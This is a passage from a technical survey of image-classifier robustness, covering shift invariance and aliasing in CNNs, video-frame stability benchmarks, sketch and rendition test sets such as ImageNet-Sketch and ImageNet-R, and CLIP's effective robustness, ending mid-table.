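In signal processing this fault is called aliasing, and the standard remedy is to apply a low-pass filter before sampling. Samples represent a signal faithfully only if it doesn't vary too quickly between them, and the filter blurs the signal to remove rapid variation. If each value in 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 is replaced by a weighted average of itself (weight 2) and its two neighbours (weight 1 each) before subsampling, the two outputs become 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. They still differ, but by much less, and their averages are equal.

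After one halving of the resolution, the output is guaranteed to be unaffected only by shifts that are multiples of two pixels, and each further halving doubles that number. VGG networks halve the resolution five times, so the guarantee covers only multiples of 32 pixels. Azulay and Weiss (2018) report in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that the combined subsampling factor is 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a later CNN. Exact invariance is then guaranteed for only one in 3,600 of the possible shifts in two dimensions.

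Azulay and Weiss also tested whether training makes up for this. Standard training uses random crops, so a network is as likely to be trained on a picture as on the same picture moved by a pixel, and it could in principle learn to ignore such shifts. They ran pretrained CNNs on 1,000 ImageNet validation images each and counted how often a one-pixel change altered the top label. They made the change in several ways. In the "crop" version, they cut a random square from the photograph and moved the square by one pixel. In the "black" version, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background 224 pixels wide, and moved it by one pixel.

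| Share of top labels changed | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Black background | 18% | 20% | 19% |

These figures are for networks from the PyTorch library. A ResNet-50 from another library, Keras, changed its label 14% and 29% of the time, so networks with the same architecture can differ in stability. On the translation sequences of ImageNet-P, ResNet-50 has a flip probability of 4.8%, which is close to the PyTorch crop figure. The flip rate for translation therefore measures stability in the easier case, where the object is about as large as in the training pictures.

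Azulay and Weiss attribute the difference between the two rows to what they call photographer's bias. People who photograph a Tibetan terrier mostly centre its face and fill the frame with it, so a network can fit the training set by becoming insensitive to shifts only in pictures of that kind. To test this, they measured how typical each test photograph was by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using ResNet-50's internal features. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs but changed the label of the least typical nearly 30% of the time, although all of these images came from ordinary crops. ImageNet's validation photographs share the bias, so a stability score averaged over them will overstate a classifier's stability on images from a camera that nobody aims.

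### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang added a blur before most of the subsampling steps in standard CNNs and trained them on ImageNet as usual. For ResNet-50 with the strongest of three blurs, the results were:

| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Same label for two random shifts | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Flip probability, translation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
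| mFR | 58.0 | 51.2 |
| mCE | 76.4 | 73.4 |

Ordinary ResNet-50 gives different predictions in 10.8% of comparisons between two random shifts of a picture, but in only 4.9% of one-pixel steps, because two random shifts can be many pixels apart. The blur reduces both rates by about a fifth. It also makes predictions more stable under noise, blur, rotation and scaling, but slightly less stable under changes of brightness. Accuracy rose in every architecture Zhang tried, although he had expected that it might fall because blurring discards information.

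A fifth is a modest gain for a remedy aimed at the exact cause, and Azulay and Weiss show why it falls short. Blurring before subsampling is enough in a purely linear system, but CNNs also apply a non-linear step after their filters. This step typically sets values below a threshold to zero, which can bring back the rapid variation that the blur removed. In their example, blurring and subsampling a single spike gives 0 4 4 0 at one position and 1 6 1 0 after a one-pixel shift. Both rows add up to 8, but keeping only values above 5 leaves nothing of the first row and the 6 of the second. In their tests on Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time on black backgrounds and up to 20% for unusual crops.

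Azulay and Weiss removed all subsampling from a CNN and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The network was perfectly invariant to translation and about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, at around 80%. They consider this approach too computationally demanding for larger images. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes a method that needs less computation, adaptive polyphase sampling, which chooses the set of values to keep according to their size instead of always keeping the even positions. In Zhang's example it would pick 1 1 1 1 over 0 1 0 1 whichever way the row was shifted. The evaluation used circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other. This isolates the effect of subsampling, but a real camera movement also brings new content into the frame, and no sampling rule can guarantee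 a stable prediction when that happens.

All of these experiments used CNNs. A ViT's patches are usually 16 pixels wide, so its first step amounts to subsampling by 16 without a blur, and a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. A shift by a whole patch can also change the output, because the network adds a code for each patch's position. A ViT's design therefore doesn't guarantee invariance, and its stability has to come from training. Photographer's bias is a property of the data, so it may well affect ViTs too, but the percentages above don't carry over to them. The rotation result for ViT-Base in *Prune-and-Merge* does show that geometric changes can affect ViTs.

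### Testing on neighbouring video frames

Synthetic sequences change one thing at a time by a known amount, while in a real video the camera position, object orientation, lighting and compression all change at once. Two groups built tests from real video in 2019.

Gu and colleagues used YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a large set of video clips in which people have marked objects. They took one "anchor" frame from each of 56,209 shots, along with the five frames on either side of it, at 15 frames per second. They trained 12 CNN architectures on the anchor frames, both from scratch and from ImageNet-pretrained weights. They then measured how often a network that classified an anchor correctly also classified a neighbouring frame correctly. The best networks lost only about 3% of their correct predictions on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

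But nobody had checked those frames by eye, so some of the 3% may come from frames in which the object had moved out of view or blurred. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, had four experts review 71,660 pairs of frames from this collection and from ImageNet-Vid, a video companion to ImageNet. The reviewers kept a pair only if both frames had the correct label and looked alike, and about 81% passed. They also found missing labels on 41% of the accepted YouTube anchors. The review produced two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust with 1,109 anchors and YTBB-Robust with 2,030. Each anchor has up to 20 similar neighbours.

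Shankar and colleagues count a classifier as right on an anchor only if it is right on every one of these neighbours. This worst-frame accuracy is the first measure here that the toucan program can't fool, since it requires correct answers throughout. (The drop from anchor accuracy to worst-frame accuracy can still be fooled, because the program's drop is zero.)

| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor → worst frame | YTBB-Robust, anchor → worst frame |
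|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5% → 52.5% | 57.0% → 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8% → 65.7% | 91.4% → 82.0% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8% → 70.2% | 92.9% → 84.7% |
| VGG-19, trained on ImageNet | 63.2% → 45.4% | 57.5% → 40.1% |
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | 61.9% → 41.5% | 54.4% → 38.1% |

Most of the difference between a loss of 8 to 20 points and Gu and colleagues' 3% comes from how errors are counted. Suppose there are ten videos with ten neighbouring frames each, and a classifier gets ten of the hundred frames wrong. If all ten errors fall in one video, accuracy per frame and worst-frame accuracy are both 90%. If each video has one error, accuracy per frame is still 90%, but worst-frame accuracy is zero. Real errors lie between these extremes. If errors were independent, a classifier with a 3% chance of failure per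 frame would fail at least once in 46% of 20-frame videos, but the fine-tuned networks in the table lose only 9% to 19% of their correct anchors. Accuracy per frame is more relevant to a program that takes a majority vote over a clip, because it can tolerate isolated errors, while worst-frame accuracy is more relevant to one that acts on every frame.

The human review reduced the drop for the fine-tuned ResNet-152 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust from 16.2 to 14.6 points, a smaller effect than that of changing the measure.

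VGG-19 has a higher worst-frame accuracy than ResNet-18 on both sets, which matches their ranking by mFR but not by mCE. But the margins are only two to four points and the confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak support for the mFR.

Gu and colleagues compared video with synthetic changes more directly. Across their 24 networks, the share of correct answers kept on neighbouring video frames had a correlation of 0.97 with the share kept under small translations. The correlation was 0.96 for changes of saturation, 0.95 for hue and 0.93 for brightness, but 0.65 for Gaussian noise, 0.40 for JPEG compression and −0.10 for pixelation. This suggests that the translation sequences of ImageNet-P are a better guide to behaviour on video than the full mFR, which gives noise a fifth of the weight. The high correlations may overstate the relationship, because the 12 networks pretrained on ImageNet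 were all more accurate than the 12 trained from scratch, and more accurate networks kept more of their answers. The gap between the two groups could therefore account for much of the agreement.

The video sets also miss some failures. ImageNet-Vid has 30 broad classes that cover 293 of ImageNet's 1,000, and YouTube-BoundingBoxes has even fewer. If the label is "dog", a network that switches from whippet to greyhound between frames is right both times, whereas ImageNet-P counts a flip. Flips also don't affect worst-frame accuracy on a video whose anchor frame the network got wrong. Shankar and colleagues discarded pairs with fast motion or heavy blur, the conditions in which a real system is most likely to fail. Their figures therefore measure instability between frames that look the same to people, not performance on video in general.

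### Adversarial training and everyday stability

Tests on natural video also cast doubt on a favourable result from the synthetic tests. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing cut a ResNet-50's top-5 distance by 40% and its flips by about as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich took this as a sign that such training can stabilise predictions under ordinary changes, but they did not report the network's accuracy alongside it. Gu and colleagues tried the same method on their 12 architectures, with 25 settings each, and found no consistent gain on video. They single out only one improvement, of 0.8% for MobileNet-V1, a small network.

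Their measurements of pixel differences suggest a reason. These defences train a network on images in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, typically 16 on a 0 to 255 scale. Between video frames 66 milliseconds apart, the most-changed pixel differed by 213 on average, because an edge that moves by one pixel can turn a dark pixel bright. Fewer than 0.01% of the frame pairs on which a network's prediction changed from correct to incorrect were within the limit of 16.

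Shankar and colleagues tested a different adversarially trained network, a ResNeXt-101. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, its accuracy fell from 54.3% on anchor frames to 40.8% on worst frames, a loss of 13.5 points, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 15.0 points. But the ResNeXt-101 had lower anchor accuracy and lost a larger share of it, 25% against 22% for the ResNet-50. On YTBB-Robust the ResNeXt-101 lost the smaller share, 19% against 23%, and the worst-frame accuracies were almost the same, 43.2% for the ResNeXt-101 and 43.8% for the ResNet-50.

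## Building and scoring test sets of sketches and renditions

A stability test makes slight changes to a single photograph, but a test of style shift, meaning a change in how an object is depicted, needs new, reliably labelled pictures, such as drawings, paintings or photographs of toys.

Asking people to draw the pictures is slow. Sketchy contains about 75,000 drawings in 125 classes, and Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2022), in *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches*, put the drawing time at 3,921 hours, or about three minutes per drawing. They estimate that a collection seven times as large would take one person more than 13 years of full-time work. ImageNet has eight times as many classes as Sketchy, so researchers testing ImageNet classifiers have instead searched the web for existing pictures or altered ImageNet's photographs with an algorithm.

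### Searching for sketches: ImageNet-Sketch

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They worked in four steps:

1. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, and limited the results to black and white.
2. They took 100 results per class.
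3. They deleted irrelevant pictures by hand, along with pictures of similar but different classes.
4. Where fewer than 50 pictures remained, they added flipped and rotated copies.

Collecting pictures this way takes little effort, and the pictures are independent of the ImageNet validation photographs, unlike those in ImageNet-C. But the quality of a class depends on what a search for its name returns. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and only manual cleaning can separate their drawings.

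The cleaning missed some errors. When Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reused the drawings for a test set in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, they left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images, and the whole "pirate ship" class, which they describe as incorrectly collected. One bad class in 1,000 can change the overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. The duplicates matter more for results on single classes. If a classifier gets 40% of a class right, the standard error of that figure is about 7 points with 50 different drawings. If 25 of the 50 are mirror images of the others, it is closer to 10 points, because a classifier will usually give a drawing and its mirror image the same label. Rotated copies cause a different problem, since a drawing on its side may be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to style.

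The number of images is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues describe 50,000 images, 50 per class, and so do the project's GitHub page, *ImageNet Sketch*, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet-Sketch*. The data set catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 50,889 images but also 50 per class, which can't both be right. The original results favour the larger number. AlexNet correctly classified 5,025 drawings that a second network also got right and 1,098 that the second network missed. This total of 6,123 matches AlexNet's published accuracy of 12.04% only if the test had about 50,850 images. With 50,000, the accuracy would have been 12.2%. The difference is small, but it means that some classes have more than 50 images and therefore count for more in an average over images. A paper that uses the set should state how many images it scored and whether it averaged over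 images or over classes.

Many ImageNet classes would also look the same when drawn. For their collection, Efthymiadis and colleagues merged classes whose objects have the same shape, such as Indian and African elephants or laptops and notebooks, and put all the dog breeds into one class. This left 690 classes, whereas ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000. A drawing of a Dalmatian can show the spots, but many drawings of terriers probably don't contain enough detail to identify the breed, so even a perfect classifier would score below 100% on ImageNet-Sketch.

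The first results are now mainly of historical interest. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy on the sketches was 12.0% and its top-5 accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 0.1% and 0.5% for guessing. Its top-1 accuracy on photographs is about 56.5%. Wang and colleagues trained AlexNet further with a penalty for being able to predict the class from small patches alone, and this version reached 13.1% top-1 accuracy on the sketches. The best variant, which was also trained on altered photographs, reached 15.0%.

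The second network scored one point higher than AlexNet, but many individual answers changed. It got 1,617 drawings right that AlexNet missed, and missed 1,098 that AlexNet got right. Wang and colleagues read some of AlexNet's errors, such as labelling a stethoscope "hook" or an Afghan hound "mop", as a sign that it followed local patterns. But their own network labelled three keyboards "crossword puzzle", including two drawn with keys missing, so individual errors are weak evidence about how a network works.

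### Collecting and filtering renditions: ImageNet-R

A rendition is any depiction of an object other than an ordinary photograph of the real thing. The people who collected ImageNet told their annotators to exclude paintings and drawings, so a classifier trained only on ImageNet has seen few renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues collected renditions of ImageNet classes in a test set called ImageNet-R. They searched mainly on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, combining a class name with a style, as in "lighthouse cartoon". The styles included embroidery, graffiti, origami, sculpture, tattoo, toy and video game. Paid online workers then picked out the pictures that showed a rendition of the class. In a second round, graduate students checked each label and removed pictures that fit more than one label. The final set has 30,000 images, including cleaned drawings from ImageNet-Sketch.

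Each picture in ImageNet-R was therefore checked more than the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, but the set covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose classes that have plenty of renditions ("strawberry" was easier to find than "radiator") and left out ones that annotators would struggle to tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They also wanted any wrong answer to be a glaring one, but their choice of classes only partly achieves this. The full list, in the supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021), has 31 dog breeds. Two of them, "toy poodle" and "standard poodle", differ mainly in size, which a cartoon rarely shows.

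ImageNet-R contains drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two tests are not independent. If a training method improves both scores, part of the agreement comes from the shared pictures.

TensorFlow's catalogue entry for ImageNet-R wrongly describes the set as containing only images that ResNet-50 fails to classify, which would change how to interpret the scores. The selection steps above include no such filter, and ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly. The description fits ImageNet-A, another 200-class set, whose makers discarded images that ResNet-50 models recognised. ResNet-50 classifies 2.2% of ImageNet-A correctly.

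### Synthesising styles: Stylized-ImageNet

Search engines return whatever people have drawn, in the poses and styles they chose. Geirhos and colleagues instead made Stylized-ImageNet by giving each ImageNet photograph the surface appearance of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. They stylised each photograph once and kept ImageNet's classes and labels, so making the dataset takes computing time but no new annotation.

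The method is adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie published in 2017. It works as follows:

1. A trained network converts the photograph and the painting into stacks of feature maps. Each map holds numbers for how strongly one visual pattern, such as fine diagonal lines, occurs at each position.
2. For every map, AdaIN rescales the photograph's values $x$ so that their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ match those of the painting's values $y$:

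$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

3. A second network turns the rescaled maps back into a picture.

Suppose one map of the photograph has the values 1 and 3 at two positions, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the painting's map has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the new values are 3 and 7. The second position still has the higher value, so the result keeps the photograph's layout, but the overall amount of the pattern now comes from the painting. Geirhos and colleagues used the method at full strength, without mixing any of the photograph's original values back in. They chose it partly because the method they used for their cue-conflict images would have taken far too long on all of ImageNet.

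Some of the texture that identifies a class could survive the rescaling. Geirhos and colleagues checked for this with BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 in which each unit responds to only a small square of the image. This square, called the receptive field, is at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. A BagNet can use the texture inside each square but not how the squares fit together into an object. If Stylized-ImageNet still contained the useful local texture, a BagNet trained on it should do about as well as one trained on photographs.

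The table gives top-5 accuracies. In the second and third columns, each network was tested on the kind of image it trained on. The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Network | Photographs | Stylised images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 85% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 86.4% | 48.9% | 57% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 80.3% | 29.3% | 36% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 70.0% | 10.0% | 14% |

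A BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares puts the right class among its top five for 70% of photographs, but only 10% of stylised images. ResNet-50, which can combine information from the whole picture, loses much less accuracy. So stylising removes most of the local information, but not all of it, since guessing would give 0.5%. The 33-pixel result is harder to interpret because a square of that size may contain an eye or a small wheel, which involves shape as much as texture.

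The control works only because the networks trained on stylised images. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs gets just 16.4% of Stylized-ImageNet right by top-5 accuracy, against 79.0% for the same architecture trained on stylised images. Most of its failures are therefore not due to missing information. (Training on these images also changes which cues a network prefers, but that is a separate use of the data set.)

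Stylized-ImageNet tests whether a classifier can still recognise an object after the image's texture is replaced. The object's proportions and pose stay the same, as do the outlines in the background. An artist may change all of these, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a classifier will recognise real drawings.

### Training on several styles: PACS and DomainNet

The three sets above usually test classifiers trained on photographs. Research on domain generalisation instead allows training on several styles and tests the classifier on one it has not seen. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced PACS for this purpose in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. PACS is named after its four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It has 9,991 images in seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person), taken from Google Images and three existing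 collections. A researcher trains on three styles and tests on the fourth, repeating this for each style. Earlier benchmarks of this kind contained only photographs from different cameras or collections. Li and colleagues argued that in those cases one could simply gather more photographs, whereas some art styles will never have enough examples.

DomainNet is a larger set with 345 classes and six styles: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and doodles from the online game *Quick, Draw!*. Efthymiadis and colleagues report that it contains about 173,000 photographs and 172,500 doodles, with exactly 500 doodles per class.

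Sketch accuracies on PACS and ImageNet-Sketch are not directly comparable. AlexNet classifies 54% of the PACS sketches correctly when trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, while its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is 12%. Much of the difference comes from the number of classes, since PACS has only seven and random guessing gets 14% right. The extra styles in training probably help as well. Efthymiadis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 only on the PACS photographs, and it got 32.6% of the sketches right, although it is generally more accurate than AlexNet. This comparison is rough because ResNet-18 also had fewer training pictures.

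### Scoring 200 classes out of 1,000

ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so one can run an ImageNet classifier on it and compare the accuracy directly with the usual validation accuracy. ImageNet-R takes more care. An ImageNet classifier produces a score $z_k$ for each of 1,000 classes $k$, and the prediction is normally the class with the highest score. For ImageNet-R, the convention is to look only at the set $S$ of 200 classes that occur in the test:

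$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{k\in S} z_k$$

Class masking ignores a classifier's scores for classes outside the test set. Suppose a classifier sees a cartoon of a violin and gives "cello" a score of 8.1, "violin" 7.9 and every other class less than 5. Without masking, it incorrectly predicts "cello". With masking, it correctly predicts "violin", because "cello" is not among the test set's 200 classes.

The code needs a list of the output positions of the 200 ImageNet-R classes. Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r* builds this list by looking up each class's identifier in the full ImageNet list. In TensorFlow's version of the data, the labels keep the original 0 to 999 numbering. If a program keeps only the 200 scores without converting these labels, it will count almost every correct answer as wrong. An accuracy near zero is a good reason to check the label conversion.

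Masking can change a score greatly. Efthymiadis and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on photographs from 874 classes and tested it on drawings from several collections. They scored each collection once with all 874 classes allowed and once with only the classes that have drawings in the test:

| Test drawings | Classes with drawings | Accuracy, all 874 classes allowed | Accuracy, test classes only |
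|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 11.6% | 42.2% |
| Sketchy | 125 | 3.9% | 12.4% |
| TU-Berlin | 223 | 12.0% | 13.9% |
| DomainNet doodles | 345 | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Both columns use the same network and drawings. The effect is largest for PACS, where masking removes 867 wrong options. Efthymiadis and colleagues consider the last column unrealistic, because in practice nobody knows in advance which classes will appear, and report it only to provide some intuition. Their objection is fair if the aim is to predict performance in use, but masking is acceptable for comparing classifiers as long as everyone does it the same way.

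In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and could test them only on the 35 of these that are also in ImageNet-R. Their ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 23% on those 35 classes, which isn't comparable to the 36.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R's 200 classes.

### The gap between photographs and renditions

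To find out how much a classifier loses on renditions, one has to subtract its error on photographs of the same 200 classes. These photographs are the ImageNet validation images for those classes, sometimes called ImageNet-200. The published figures for ResNet-50 show why the full validation set won't do:

1. On all 1,000 classes, ResNet-50's error on photographs is 23.9%.
2. On the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, its error on photographs is 7.9%.
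3. On ImageNet-R itself, its error is 63.9%.

The correct comparison is between the second and third figures, which gives a loss of 56.0 points. Comparing the first and third gives only 40.0 points. This understates the loss by 16 points because the 200 classes are easier to tell apart than the full 1,000, and because masking leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from.

The gap, like the relative corruption error, can be small because a classifier does badly on photographs. The table uses figures from Hendrycks and colleagues, and its last column is accuracy on ImageNet-R divided by accuracy on the photographs.

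| Network | Error on photographs, 200 classes | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap in points | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 | 39% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 | 44% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 | 42% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 | 51% |

The adversarially trained network has the smallest gap and keeps a larger share of its accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it recognises fewer renditions than any other network in the table. The gap and the share kept can therefore mislead unless the error on ImageNet-R is reported with them.

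The last row combines AugMix with DeepAugment, which makes distorted training images by running photographs through an image-processing network whose internal values have been scrambled. The combination cuts the error on renditions by 10.7 points and barely changes the error on photographs. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times as many labelled photographs, lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R only to 62.8%. Models trained on pictures from the web do far better, although those pictures may include renditions.

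### What a low score leaves open

A sketch on white paper lacks the colour, shading, background and texture of a photograph. Wang and colleagues give the example of sea turtles, which people mostly photograph in the sea, and tortoises, which they mostly photograph on land. A classifier can learn to tell the two apart by their surroundings. If it fails on a drawing of a sea turtle, it may have relied on the water, the colour or the texture of the shell, and the score doesn't show which.

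Some experiments remove one property at a time. Geirhos and colleagues showed four CNNs 160 objects on white backgrounds. The CNNs recognised nearly all of them in both colour and greyscale, but did much worse on black silhouettes and worse still on outlines drawn by an edge detector. They therefore didn't need colour or a natural background to recognise these pictures. This probably doesn't extend to harder images, because the researchers chose only pictures that all four CNNs already classified correctly.

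Even when nothing important is missing, a picture can look too unlike the training photographs for a classifier to recognise it. Geirhos and colleagues name this as a confound in their silhouette and outline tests. Wang and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 classified about 92% of the small CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, 87.7% after conversion to greyscale, and only 62.8% when they inverted the colours, as in a photographic negative. A negative keeps the outlines, the pattern of texture and the background, so the loss of almost 30 points must come from the unfamiliar colours.

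Sketches contain enough information for a CNN to learn from. Sangkloy, Burnell and colleagues (2016) note in *The Sketchy Database* that networks trained on drawings can recognise the 250 classes of an earlier collection with roughly human-level accuracy. Efthymiadis and colleagues used no drawings in training. Their ResNet-101, trained on the ordinary photographs from Sketchy, recognised 11.4% of its drawings. When they converted the same photographs to thin black-and-white outlines before training, it recognised 49.7%. A low sketch score for a photograph-trained CNN therefore mostly reflects what it learned from photographs, and is poor evidence that CNNs can't use outlines.

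Drawings also distort shape. Sangkloy and colleagues describe elephants with oversized ears, spiders with smiling mouths, and animals with stick-figure limbs. People usually still understand such drawings, but a classifier that relied entirely on accurate shape might not. A low score can therefore reflect strong reliance on either shape or texture.

Another complication with ImageNet-R is that its styles remove different visual information. A plush toy keeps colour and shading and has its own texture, while a line drawing keeps only contours. Overall accuracy averages over the styles in the proportions that Flickr and the earlier sketch collection happened to supply, so two classifiers with the same score may fail on different styles.

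## What a high sketch score shows when the training data contained sketches

A classifier trained only on ImageNet has had little training on sketches. Web-trained models have had more, because they learn from hundreds of millions of internet pictures, usually with captions. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers) and is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture, researchers write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a violin", and choose the class whose caption vector is closest to the picture's vector. They call this zero-shot classification because the model has had no training on that list of classes.

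### Scores from AlexNet to 2025

The table gives top-1 accuracies and the year in which each model or method appeared. The figures for ResNet-101 and the two smaller CLIP models (ViT-B/32) are from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). Those for the larger CLIP model (ViT-B/16) are from *SCAP* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and those for DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 are from the DINOv3 paper.

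| Model | Year | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.5% | 12.0% | – |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 76.1% | – | 36.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 77.2% | 27.6% | 39.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 2021 | 63.4% | 42.3% | 69.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 2021 | 62.9% | 49.4% | 73.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 2021 | – | 46.1% | 74.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | – | – | 81.1% |
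| CLIP ViT-B/16 with SCAP | 2025 | – | 51.7% | 81.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 89.1% | – | 92.2% |

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. The smaller CLIP models are about 14 points less accurate than ResNet-101 on ordinary photographs, but 15 to 22 points more accurate on sketches and 29 to 34 points more accurate on renditions.

The rows differ in what they measure. The plain CLIP rows are zero-shot, while the DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 rows use a trained linear classifier. SCAP adjusts CLIP during the test, using batches of 64 unlabelled test pictures, so its scores come from a model already adapted to the drawings. No row is from 2026, and newer encoders may well score higher.

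### Effective robustness

Accuracy on a shifted test set usually rises with accuracy on ImageNet, so a higher sketch score may only mean that a classifier is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) account for this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plot accuracy on the shifted set against ImageNet accuracy for many ordinary ImageNet classifiers and fit a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line.

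Before fitting, they rescale both axes with the logit, $\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. The expected shifted accuracy for a classifier with ImageNet accuracy $x$ is then

$$\beta(x)=\text{logit}^{-1}\left(a\cdot\text{logit}(x)+b\right)$$

and the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\right)$$

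Two networks from the table are enough to show the arithmetic for sketches:

1. AlexNet's accuracies of 56.5% and 12.0% have logits of 0.26 and −1.99. ResNet-101's 77.2% and 27.6% have logits of 1.22 and −0.97.
2. The line through these two points has slope $a = 1.07$ and intercept $b = -2.27$.
3. The CLIP model trained on LAION-400M has an ImageNet accuracy of 62.9%, with a logit of 0.53. The line gives 1.07 × 0.53 − 2.27 = −1.70, which converts back to an expected sketch accuracy of about 15%.
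4. Its actual sketch accuracy is 49.4%, so its effective robustness is about 34 points.

A line through two networks is only a rough guide. At an ImageNet accuracy of 68.3%, it gives a sketch accuracy of 19%, while the published line that Mayilvahanan and colleagues use gives about 14%. This five-point difference matters little next to 34 points, but it is larger than the small gains that many training methods produce.

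Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and fitted their lines to the 78 standard ones. Their natural shifts included no sketches or renditions. Only training on much more data gave accurate networks any clear effective robustness, and the gains were small. On their new photograph collections, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes, 1.5 points for networks trained on Instagram pictures, and slightly below zero for a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures.

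A training method can also produce positive effective robustness while lowering accuracy on the shifted data. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and recommend a training method only if both its effective and relative robustness are positive.

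The line may also depend on how a model is trained. Feuer and colleagues warn that several studies, following work by Miller and colleagues in 2021, have extrapolated trends from low-accuracy models to accuracies that no existing model of that kind has reached. In their experiments on 15 million LAION images, networks trained on class labels taken from the captions were sometimes more robust than networks trained on the captions themselves. On YFCC, a collection of Flickr images, the label-trained networks were always less robust. So CLIP could sit above an ImageNet line partly because of its training method and labels, and a comparison needs to hold these fixed.

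### Removing pictures that resemble the test

The obvious explanation for CLIP's 34 points is that its training data contained the test drawings or near-copies of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings in LAION-400M, but of only 18 of the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised about 35% of the drawings that were least similar to anything in its training data, and up to 69% of those with a copy there. This correlation alone doesn't show that the copies raised the score, because a typical drawing of a violin, for example, is probably both easier to recognise and more common on the web.

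They therefore changed the training data and trained CLIP again from scratch. They measured similarity by comparing image vectors from an existing CLIP model, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The procedure was:

1. Remove duplicates from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million pictures, and add ImageNet's training photographs.
2. For each test drawing, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
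3. Delete every web picture that is more similar to the drawing than that image is. If the closest ImageNet image to a violin drawing has a similarity of 0.6, every web picture above 0.6 goes.
4. Train a new CLIP ViT-B/32 on what remains.

After this, each drawing is as far from the new training set as it is from ImageNet.

| Training set | Pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
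| Web pictures plus ImageNet | 201.0 million | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
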